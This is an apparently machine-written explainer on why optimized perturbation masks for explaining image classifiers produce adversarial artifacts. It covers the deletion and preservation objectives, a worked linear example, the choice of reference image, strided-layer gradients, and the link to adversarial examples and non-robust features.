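# Adversarial artifacts in optimized perturbation masks

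## What is an optimized mask meant to show?

An optimized perturbation mask is meant to explain why an image classifier gave a particular answer about a particular picture. A computer searches for a small region whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence in its answer, or for a small region that is enough to preserve the answer. The user then interprets that region as the part of the picture on which the answer depended. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) proposed the method. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017), developed in parallel, introduced a closely related method that trains a second network to produce such masks in one pass instead of running a new search for each picture. Both papers also reported that when the search can control every pixel of the mask, it often returns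 patterns that disrupt the classifier's answer without marking anything the classifier had used, a characteristic failure of the method.

### The classifier, its score and its gradient

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a number for each class on a fixed list. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is typical of this literature. It takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network computes a raw score for every class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Below, f_c(x) stands for the classifier's output for class c on image x.

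Authors differ on whether that output is the raw score or the probability. Fong and Vedaldi minimize the probability, while Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use the raw score. The choice matters because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that a search can raise the probability of a class by lowering the scores of other classes. Conversely, the probability of "dog" falls if something in the picture raises the score of "tennis ball", even when the score of "dog" has not changed.

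Because the network is differentiable, one can also compute, for each pixel, how fast the score f_c would change if that pixel changed slightly. These rates form the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into an early kind of saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

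Fong and Vedaldi object to reading the gradient this way, using the example of a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Its gradient is w for every picture, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty field get the same map, which therefore cannot explain what in either picture produced its score. Measuring how the score changes as the pixels begin to fade to black instead gives w multiplied pixel by pixel with x, which does depend on the picture. The problem is milder in a deep network, which is not linear, but they think it still helps explain why gradient maps can highlight areas where the image holds nothing of obvious interest.

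### Why hide parts of the picture?

A saliency explanation is a claim about which regions of an image a classifier used to produce a particular output. Dabkowski and Gal give an example of why this matters. If "polar bear" is the only class in a dataset whose pictures contain snow, a classifier can label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Its accuracy would not reveal this, but hiding the bear and leaving the snow would, because the classifier would still output "polar bear".

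Zeiler and Fergus ran an early version of this test by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the network's output at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" when the face was covered but a nearby ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, but the strongest feature they found in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, so inspecting that feature alone would have suggested the wrong region.

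Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods based on removal. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a case that lacks one circumstance and is otherwise the same. Fong and colleagues say that such a test has a clear meaning from the outset. With most other saliency maps, researchers draw the map first and justify it afterwards, for instance by noting that it highlights the object.

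Keeping the image "otherwise the same" is difficult because a classifier needs a value at every pixel, so deleted pixels have to be replaced with pixels from a reference image, r. The reference is usually a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the original, and all of these have side effects. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a plain green patch, which may count as grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Blur is gentler but removes less. A mountain range or a seashore survives it fairly well, and Covert and colleagues argue that blurring never fully removes a region, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones.

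What a mask shows always depends on its reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates the general point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the two inputs share the credit equally, but with a reference of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both results are correct because they make different comparisons.

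### The mask and the two objectives

A sliding square has a fixed shape and covers one place at a time, so it can miss a prediction that rests on two regions jointly. A mask removes that limit. It assigns to each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, and the classifier receives the masked image

x̂ = m·x + (1−m)·r

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. At m(u) = 0.7 the pixel is seven parts original and three parts reference. Some papers use the opposite convention, and the blur line of Fong and Vedaldi's own formula, as printed, runs opposite to the lines for constant colour and noise beside it; the convention here is always that 1 keeps. Their blur also differs slightly from the blend above, because the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel, whereas Dabkowski and Gal mix the original with one heavily blurred copy.

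The deletion objective is to hide as little as possible while making the class score fall:

minimize over m: λ·‖1−m‖₁ + f_c(x̂)

The term ‖1−m‖₁ sums 1−m(u) over all pixels, so it measures how much of the image the mask hides. The optimized mask should hide the smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from recognizing the class.

The preservation objective is to keep as little as possible while holding the score up:

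minimize over m: λ·‖m‖₁ − f_c(x̂)

Its solution should be the smallest region that suffices for the class by itself.

The smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region of the same picture can be quite different. Dabkowski and Gal found both for a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region showed little more than parts of one seal's face and whiskers. The classifier was still over 90% confident in "seal", although Dabkowski and Gal thought a person would struggle to recognize the animal from that region. The smallest destroying region was much larger because one visible seal is enough for the classifier, so the mask had to cover all of them.

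Without the size penalty, both problems have useless answers, because hiding the entire image usually destroys the score and keeping the entire image preserves it. The weight λ sets the penalty per pixel. If f_c is a probability and λ is 0.0001, hiding 1,000 pixels completely adds 0.1 to the deletion objective, so it improves the objective only if the probability drops by more than 0.1. Since a probability cannot drop by more than 1, a mask that hides more than the equivalent of 10,000 pixels, about a fifth of a 224×224 image, is always worse than no mask. The penalty depends only on the total amount hidden, so it is the same for 500 pixels hidden completely as for 50,000 pixels that each fade by one hundredth towards the reference.

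There is no obviously correct λ. Fong and colleagues object that a classifier's response and a mask's area have no common scale, so there is no clear way to compare the masks that different values of λ produce. Their alternative fixes the area to keep beforehand, finds the mask of that area that gives the highest score, and looks for the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen threshold. In one of their examples, a mask keeping about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture did. The hidden parts may have been lowering the score, or the masked image may contain evidence for the class that the original lacked. We can't tell which from the score alone.

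### Searching over 50,176 numbers

A free mask has one independent value per pixel and is restricted only in its size, so for a 224 × 224 image it has 50,176 unknowns. If every pixel were either kept or hidden, finding the best mask for certain could mean trying all 2^50,176 subsets of pixels, a number with 15,105 digits. Covert and colleagues describe the deletion objective as this kind of subset search, which researchers solve only in a relaxed form.

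The relaxation is to allow fractional mask values. The objective then changes smoothly with the mask, and gradient descent becomes available. One starts from some mask, forms x̂, runs the classifier and computes how the objective would respond to a small change in each mask value. Every value then moves a little in the direction that lowers the objective, while staying between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. Fong and Vedaldi start from a centred disc just large enough to suppress the score by 99% and run 300 iterations, a trivial number beside the count of subsets. (They mostly optimize a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it, a restriction they adopted because of artifacts.)

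The masking formula shows what drives each step. By the chain rule, the rate at which f_c(x̂) changes with m(u) is

(x(u) − r(u)) · ∂f_c/∂x̂(u)

summed over the three colours. A pixel's mask value therefore moves quickly where the original differs strongly from the reference and where the classifier is sensitive at that point. With a black reference and a mask of all ones, this is the pixel-by-pixel product from the linear example. The difference is that the search recomputes it again and again as the picture changes, so that later steps take account of what earlier steps have already hidden.

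Replacing a search over subsets of pixels with gradient descent on a continuous mask has two drawbacks. Gradient descent is a local search, so with a deep network it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest mask that works. The mask may also contain fractional values, such as 0.97, in which case it doesn't correspond to a definite set of pixels to remove.

### Evidence, artifacts and adversarial examples

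Evidence means content of the original image that the classifier used for its prediction on that image, which need not be what a person would point to. For one photograph labeled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask picked out a spoon rather than the jar of sauce one might have expected. When they hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more, so the mask was probably right. The likely reason is that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which some browsing of the dataset appeared to confirm.

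An artifact is a mask pattern that changes the output through structure the masking itself introduces, rather than by removing or keeping evidence. The green patch that makes "giraffe" more likely is a crude example. A sliding square offers some protection against artifacts because the same square is used at every position. If grey squares themselves had disturbed Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, the pomeranian's score would have fallen wherever the square was placed, but the classifier still answered "pomeranian" for most positions. An optimized mask lacks this control because the search fits its shape to one image and one classifier.

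An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images with imperceptible changes, which they found by optimizing the pixels to increase the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, which distinguishes them from random noise.

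The deletion objective and the search for an adversarial example thus both combine a penalty on the size of a change with a reward for spoiling the output. The deletion objective contains only a size and a score, with no term for evidence, so the better mask is whichever has the lower total, whether it covers the dog's face or adds a disturbance elsewhere.

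## What does a free mask find, and why?

Both papers that introduced optimized masks show examples in which the search found a mask that disturbs the network instead of one that hides the evidence. Fong and Vedaldi give two, both for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a cup, the deletion mask that makes GoogLeNet fail adds intricate swirls along the rim. In a picture of a maypole against the sky, the mask puts sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and leaves the pole in place, yet GoogLeNet no longer recognizes the picture. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, describe the maypole case as a known failure of optimized masks.

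It is less clear how free these two masks were. In their text, Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to the plain deletion objective, which contains only a size penalty and a score. But their captions also list a weight for total variation, the penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, of 0.001 for the cup and 0.01 for the maypole. The maypole mask used the same settings for size, total variation and learning rate as the paper's successful masks. According to the captions, it differed in that the reference image was a constant colour instead of a blurred copy, and the search suppressed the five top-ranked classes together instead of a single class. For the cup, both penalties had a tenth of their usual weight, and the search applied constant colour, noise and blur jointly. So the pictures show that an optimized mask can go wrong, perhaps even with some smoothing, but they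 are weak evidence about a mask with no restriction on its shape. The top-five target may also have made the search easier, since any pattern that raises the score of a sixth class lowers the total of the five, whether or not it removes anything.

Dabkowski and Gal give a simpler example, in which they multiply the picture by the mask. This amounts to using a constant reference of zero. Their classifier labels the original photograph "tabby cat" with high confidence. After masking, the picture looks almost the same to a person, but the classifier no longer gives it that label. The cat is still clearly visible, so the mask can't have worked by removing it.

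Three pictures chosen to illustrate a problem don't show how common it is. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) tested 500 random ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, another convolutional network. They optimized masks with one value per pixel and no smoothness penalty. They used a preservation objective with random noise as the reference, and averaged the class probability over 16 noise samples. An edge detector then compared each masked picture with its original. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear only after masking, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original.

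The free masks had extremely high hallucination scores. In one photograph that the classifier correctly labels "barn", the kept pixels formed an artificial barn that was not in the original. The score isn't a pure count of artifacts, because a clean cut-out would also add some edges wherever its outline crossed a smooth area, but a single outline adds far fewer edges than a speckled mask does. The free masks were bad explanations even though they were good solutions to the problem the search had been set. Of all the methods compared, they retained the most class probability relative to the information they kept, when Kolek and colleagues measured information as entropy.

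### What the gradient measures

By the chain rule, the score changes with m(u) at a rate equal to (x(u) − r(u)) times the classifier's sensitivity to pixel u. We call this product the pixel's local contribution, c(u).

The deletion objective also includes a size penalty of λ per hidden pixel, and this penalty falls as m(u) rises. The objective therefore changes with m(u) at the rate c(u) − λ. Gradient descent lowers m(u) where c(u) is greater than λ and raises it where c(u) is smaller, within the limits of 0 and 1.

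This rule doesn't take the object's location into account. The mask will land on the maypole if the classifier is most sensitive there, but the search will hide pixels of sky just as quickly if their local contributions are as large. It will do so even if those pixels are scattered, or if hiding them leaves something that doesn't look like sky.

In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) derive the same product for a method that optimizes a sequence of masks, each hiding more than the one before. Their experiments also show that a very high score can be a bad sign. On 100 photographs, lightly smoothed masks produced a separate cluster of very high scores, which they attribute to adversarial masks. When they smoothed the masks with a 5-pixel filter, the cluster disappeared and the masks became better at pointing to the labelled object. They acknowledge that pointing at the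 object is an imperfect test, because a classifier may really be using the background. But this probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the classifier would have to have used the background mainly in the cases where the masks were rough.

Fong and Vedaldi attribute the weakness partly to training. A classifier learns from natural photographs, which almost never contain finely shaped holes, so training does little to determine its output for images that do. The mask search can freely produce such images. Dabkowski and Gal call the result overfitting, because the mask adapts to one image and one classifier and describes that combination instead of the classifier's general behaviour.

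### A linear example

A linear classifier makes the effect easy to calculate, because each pixel's contribution stays the same whatever happens to the others. Suppose a 224 × 224 picture contains an object of 2,500 pixels, about 5% of the area, and each of those pixels contributes +0.004 to the score, for a total of 10. Each of the other 47,676 pixels contributes either +0.004 or −0.004 at random. If exactly half are positive, the background adds up to zero and the picture's score is 10, all from the object. The reference image scores zero, and the size penalty is 0.003 per hidden pixel.

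Hiding a positive pixel lowers the score by 0.004 and incurs a penalty of 0.003, so it improves the objective by 0.001. A free mask therefore hides every positive pixel, 2,500 on the object and 23,838 in the background.

| Mask | Pixels hidden | Score | Size penalty | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Object hidden | 2,500 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
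| Free mask | 26,338 | −95.4 | 79.0 | −16.3 |
| Everything hidden | 50,176 | 0 | 150.5 | 150.5 |

Only 9.5% of the pixels that the free mask hides lie on the object. The mask would look like a solid patch in the shape of the object, surrounded by random speckle, and the speckle would account for most of the fall in the score.

Changing the penalty doesn't help. The mask hides all 26,338 positive pixels if the penalty is below 0.004 and nothing if it is above. Fixing the number of hidden pixels at 2,500 doesn't help either, because hiding any 2,500 positive pixels lowers the score by 10, and the object is only one of a vast number of such sets. The preservation objective has the same problem, since the mask keeps the 26,338 positive pixels and drops the rest. This raises the score to 105.4, more than ten times the score of the full picture.

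The speckle is an artifact because it comes from an imbalance that the mask created. Every background pixel the mask hides did add 0.004, but the background as a whole added nothing because its positive and negative pixels cancelled. They stopped cancelling only because the mask removed the positive pixels and left the negative ones. Of the total fall of 105.4, the object accounts for 10 and the imbalance for the other 95.4.

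Unlike the classifier in this example, a real network is not linear, so the contribution of one pixel depends on the others. This can favour real evidence. An eye or a wheel may matter much more as a whole than the sum of its pixels would suggest, so a search that starts to hide it gets a large reward. Nonlinearity can also make artifacts worse, because a mask on a network can create a shape that the network responds to, such as Kolek and colleagues' barn, whereas a mask on a linear classifier can only remove contributions that the picture already had.

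Pixels in a photograph are also correlated, since neighbours tend to have similar colours, and a network's filters respond to groups of pixels. Positive and negative contributions may therefore come in small clumps, which leaves the search fewer independent choices than the example allows. The example is also a hard case for the method because its object pixels are no stronger than its background pixels. If each object pixel contributed 0.006 and the penalty were 0.005, the free mask would hide exactly the object. A free mask can therefore work, but only when the evidence is stronger at each pixel than everything around it. Consistency over a large area does not make up for weak evidence at each pixel.

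### Why constant colours and noise make it easier

The difference between the image and the reference, x(u) − r(u), limits how far the mask can change a pixel. Suppose a patch of clear sky has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the reference is a constant grey of 120, the mask can darken any pixel there by up to 80 levels, and by choosing a different amount for each pixel it can draw almost any pattern on the sky. If the reference is a blurred copy of the picture, the same pixel might have a reference value of 199. The mask can then change it by at most one level, which leaves very little room to create a pattern.

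This fits the maypole example, where the reference was a constant colour and the marks appeared in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi give the same reason in general terms, saying that constant colour and noise allow sharp contrasts that blur does not. A single fixed noise image has a further drawback. Its values vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so the search can replace only the pixels where the noise happens to push the score in the desired direction.

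Dabkowski and Gal note that a blurred reference makes high-frequency artifacts much harder to generate, but warn that they may still occur. In fur, foliage or the edge of an object, the original image differs from its blurred copy by the fine detail that blurring removes. A free mask can keep some of that detail and delete the rest, pixel by pixel, and so form a new fine pattern.

The protection also has a drawback, which follows from the same formula. Where x(u) and r(u) are nearly equal, c(u) is nearly zero however much the classifier relies on that area. A blurred reference therefore prevents the search from drawing marks on a smooth sky, but also from revealing that the classifier was using the sky's blue. This explains the weakness of blur on seashores and mountains that Dabkowski and Gal describe.

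### Half-transparent masks

Fong and colleagues define the mask as binary, but optimizing it by gradient descent requires fractional values, which allow a kind of solution that a binary mask does not.

In the linear example, the mask can bring the score from 10 to 0 by fading all 26,338 positive pixels by 9.5% towards the reference, without hiding any pixel completely. The size penalty adds up the fading, so it is 7.5, the same as for hiding the whole object. If a pixel differs from the reference by 60 brightness levels, a 9.5% fade changes it by less than 6 levels, which is hard to see. The tabby-cat mask probably works in a similar way.

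Gradient descent also reaches such faint masks before any others. If the search starts with every pixel kept, all the positive pixels have the same local contribution and fade together. By the time the score has fallen to zero, each has faded by only 9.5%. A search on the raw score would continue until the pixels were fully hidden, but a search on the probability may stop earlier. The probability hardly changes once it is close to zero, so each pixel's local contribution shrinks. When c(u) has fallen to λ, gradient descent stops changing the pixel and leaves it partly transparent.

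Rounding exposes this kind of solution. When every value in the faint linear mask is rounded to 0 or 1, they all become 1 and the score returns to 10. So the mask did not identify any set of pixels whose removal would change the answer.

Half-transparent values can also create content that neither image contained. Sagemüller and Verdier give the example of a photograph of a person half-blended into a photograph of a hallway. A human viewer would see something like a ghost, rather than a person who is 50% present. They suspect that a classifier may likewise assign such blends to a different class altogether, so their algorithm regularly nudges mask values towards 0 or 1.

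It isn't clear how much the nudging helps. In a comparison of settings on 100 images, one variant of their method pointed to the labelled object more often without the nudging on three of the four reported measures. Both versions smoothed the masks heavily, so we can't tell from this comparison what nudging would do for a free mask. The linear example suggests it wouldn't be enough, because the mask that drives the score to −95.4 is already binary.

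### Where the fine sensitivity comes from

The linear example assumed that positive and negative contributions lie next to each other throughout the image. This happens in real convolutional networks partly because of how they shrink an image as they process it. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. As a result, the filter also multiplies different pixels by different weights.

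*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an input of 16 by 16 pixels, all equal to 1, and a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. At a stride of 2 the filter positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore +1 at three pixels in each 2 by 2 block and −1 at the fourth, a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

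The summed output is 128 before masking. With a reference of zero and any size penalty below 1, the optimal free deletion mask hides the three positive pixels in every block, which lowers the output to −64. This mask is a regular grid even though the input is blank. With the common 3 by 3 filter, the imbalance is milder but remains, because four weights apply to some pixels and only one to others.

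Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, looked for the same kind of pattern in the gradients of full-sized ImageNet networks. They found a jump in fine detail at each max-pooling layer, which shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the way back through the network, the gradient goes only to the pixel that supplied that value. When they replaced max-pooling with averaging, which shares the gradient among the pixels in the window, much of the fine detail disappeared. An untrained network behaved similarly to a trained one, so the architecture contributes at least as much to the pattern as training does.

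It is harder to tell whether this fine structure matters to the classifier's behaviour. Muzellec and colleagues removed the fine detail from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the network's output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as those from the full gradient, which suggests that the fine detail is mostly noise.

Herdt and colleagues found evidence that points the other way. They replaced all but the first of a network's strided layers with smoother substitutes trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs. This barely affected ResNet-34's accuracy, which fell from 73.29% to 73.12%. But the smoothed networks' saliency maps did worse on a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the prediction fails. Their average score was 11.8% higher (lower is better). Herdt and colleagues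 think the likely reason is that the original networks weight some pixels more than others and so depend on fewer of them. The smoothed networks did slightly better on a companion test that adds pixels back, so the evidence is mixed.

The two results are compatible if we distinguish typical changes to an image from changes selected by a search. In the linear example, hiding a random half of the pixels leaves a score of about 5, because the contributions of the hidden background pixels still roughly cancel. The free mask also hides about half the pixels, but it lowers the score to −95.4. Fine sensitivity can therefore have almost no influence on the effect of an average disturbance, yet determine the effect of one that gradient descent has fitted to that sensitivity. Researchers who study adversarial examples have long relied on this difference.

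### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Its architecture also gives its gradients structure. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), gradient-based maps for a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels consistently show a visible patchwork. The paper's explanation is that the gradient passes back through the patch-encoding step separately for each patch. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a finer texture for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The texture lines up with the windows, though the paper reports this as a visual impression, not a measurement.

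Muzellec and colleagues likewise found that their results for a vision transformer agreed with those for their main convolutional network. *DAVE* (2026) identifies the attention mechanism and similar parts, whose operation depends on the input, as another source of trouble. A transformer's gradient mixes what the network does to the picture with how that operation would change if the picture changed. Its method discards the second component and averages over many altered inputs to suppress the remaining rapid fluctuations.

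Transformers are also vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to an image. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) examines, layer by layer, how such changes alter a transformer's internal representation of the image, although a person can't see the difference.

These findings concern gradients and adversarial changes, so we can still only infer how free masks behave on transformers. The rule comparing c(u) with λ holds for any differentiable classifier, so free masks should fail on transformers too. If the gradient maps are a guide, the marks would tend to follow patch and window borders instead of forming the fine grid that strided layers tend to produce.

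## Are these artifacts adversarial examples, and do they reveal anything true?

Optimizing a mask and attacking a classifier are nearly the same calculation. We can write any masked image as the original picture plus a change δ:

x̂ = x + δ, where δ = (1−m)·(r−x)

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label while every pixel of x + δ keeps a valid value. They couldn't solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of δ and a loss that falls as the output moves towards the wrong label. The deletion objective has the same form, but it allows different changes and measures their size differently.

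### How a mask differs from an ordinary attack

An attack on a 224 × 224 colour picture can raise or lower 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A mask has 50,176 numbers, one for each pixel, and each can only move its pixel along the straight line between the original colour and the reference colour. With a black reference, the mask can darken a pixel but can't lighten it or change its hue.

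The limits on the changes differ too. Goodfellow and colleagues let no pixel value change by more than a small amount ε, whereas a mask's size penalty limits the hidden area. For a greyscale picture, 1−m(u) equals |δ(u)| divided by |r(u)−x(u)|, so the penalty adds up the changes after dividing each by the largest change the mask could make at that pixel. Changing a pixel by 6 levels counts as 0.1 of a hidden pixel if the picture and the reference differ by 60 levels there, but only 0.03 if they differ by 200. The penalty therefore favours changes where the picture differs strongly from the reference, and it does not keep them invisible.

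Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples suggests that allowing only one direction per pixel is not a severe restriction. They argued that even a linear classifier is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Changing the picture by η changes a linear score by w·η, where w is the classifier's weights. If no value may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight, so the total effect grows with the number of values even when each change is too small to see.

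We can calculate how much the restriction weakens a mask in the earlier linear example, where every pixel contributed +0.004 or −0.004 to a score of 10. If every pixel differs from the reference by 60 brightness levels, and neither an attack nor a mask may change a pixel by more than 8 levels, an attack can use all 50,176 pixels and lower the score by 26.8. A mask can use only the 26,338 pixels whose contributions are positive, and lowers the score by 14.0. This is about half the attack's effect, but still more than enough to bring the score down to zero.

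Real networks are also vulnerable to very small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, the network that failed on the cup and the maypole, by altering each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Szegedy and colleagues showed how much the search matters by comparing attacks on handwritten digits with random noise. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Attacks with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

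### Which masked images are adversarial examples?

A masked image is an adversarial example in the strict sense only if the change is slight and the classifier's new prediction is wrong. Dabkowski and Gal's image of a tabby cat meets both conditions, because it looks almost the same and still shows a cat. The image in the linear example would qualify too, since its faint mask changed each pixel by less than 6 levels.

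The maypole picture doesn't qualify as an adversarial example, because anyone can see the marks in the sky. If a picture contains both a dog and a tennis ball, a mask that blurs the dog's face until the classifier predicts "tennis ball" is even further from an attack, because the change is large and the new label is defensible.

Preservation masks rarely produce adversarial examples, because they are meant to keep the original answer. Kolek and colleagues' picture with an artificial barn kept its correct label, so it isn't an adversarial example even though the barn is an artifact. A mask counts as an artifact because of how it changes or maintains the output, while a masked image counts as an adversarial example based on how different it looks and whether the answer is wrong.

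### Masks computed on attacked pictures

Fong and Vedaldi also worked in the opposite direction, attacking photographs first and computing masks afterwards. They used a gradient-based attack with ε = 8, then optimized a deletion mask for whatever label the classifier gave. These masks were coarse and smoothed, with 28 by 28 values, rather than free, but they still looked abnormal beside the masks for the clean photographs. Fong and Vedaldi then trained a network to tell clean from attacked pictures from the masks alone. With 4,000 training examples, it reached 93.6% accuracy on 1,000 others, far better than the same network achieved with other kinds of saliency map.

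They then applied each mask to the attacked image it came from. The search had chosen these masks to suppress the false label, not to restore the original one. Even so, the label that the classifier had given the clean image returned to first place in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. The correct label came first in 37.32%, which is lower because the classifier had misclassified some of the clean images.

An odd-looking mask can therefore be a good explanation. The attack pattern was in the classifier's input and caused the false label, so a mask that covers it marks evidence that the classifier used, even though a person would see nothing there.

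The recovery rate only moderately supports this reading, because blur damages fine attack patterns wherever it falls. Comparing the masks with randomly placed blurs of the same size would show how much of the recovery depended on their position. Fong and Vedaldi also report that the original label was always among the top five after masking, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack can succeed while leaving the original label in second place. The experiment also shows only that attacks produce odd masks, and odd masks on clean photographs can have a different cause, as the free mask in the linear example did.

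### Do artifacts tell us about normal operation?

Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts explain part of a network's behaviour. They object that artifacts don't show how a classifier behaves under normal operating conditions, which is what they want to know.

Sagemüller and Verdier object more specifically that hiding a very minor part of a picture can change its classification through neural activity quite unlike the activity that produced the original one. Such a mask, they write, is "hardly relevant for saliency purposes" because it need not involve the features behind the original classification. They picture the boundary between two classes as crinkled, with thin folds of one class reaching close to pictures of the other. Gradient descent can follow such a fold and cross the boundary very near the original picture, far from where most of the boundary lies. They present this as a crude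 sketch of a space with many thousands of dimensions.

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical of the word "artifact". They want to judge explanations using only the network and its data, not what looks sensible to a person. By that standard, a pattern that looks like an artifact may still matter to the network's decision, so smoothing a mask to make it look better could remove accurate information about that decision.

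But their own examples show how little a successful mask can prove. In one, the classifier gives a small photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". Gupta and colleagues optimized a mask for "frog", with a smoothness penalty, and then revealed the picture's pixels in the mask's order, leaving the rest grey. The probability of "frog", averaged over every number of revealed pixels, was about 0.71. They point out that the positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry a signal.

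The network classifies the masked picture as a frog, so the mask reveals something true about the network. But it can't explain a "frog" classification of the original photograph, because the network classified that photograph as a bird. A mask for "bird" made by the same procedure might also rely on artifacts, even though "bird" was the original answer.

The disagreement is partly about what a mask should show. A free mask reliably finds something the classifier can respond to, but someone asking about a particular photograph wants to know what the classifier did respond to. The case for taking artifacts seriously is stronger if the patterns also occur in ordinary pictures and help the classifier label those pictures correctly.

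### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails this second test, because small changes to the pictures can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

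Their main experiment trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong. They took a training picture, say of a dog, picked another class, such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

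The new network learned something useful from the alterations, which suggests that they were not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the new labels at random, the network correctly classified 63.3% of the test pictures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

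In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned only from the visible content would have done very badly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the class named by the label.

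Ilyas and colleagues also argue that if a model relies on fragile features, we can't expect explanations of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A method that favours tidy explanations will hide some of the features the model uses. On this view, the remedy has to include changing the classifier, not just smoothing the mask.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention attacks, constructed by another researcher, from which a new network could not learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations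 from them alone.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A mask that selected a few pixels in one of these parts could look like an artifact and still mark evidence for the class. This explanation is more plausible for marks on the animal than for marks in an empty sky.

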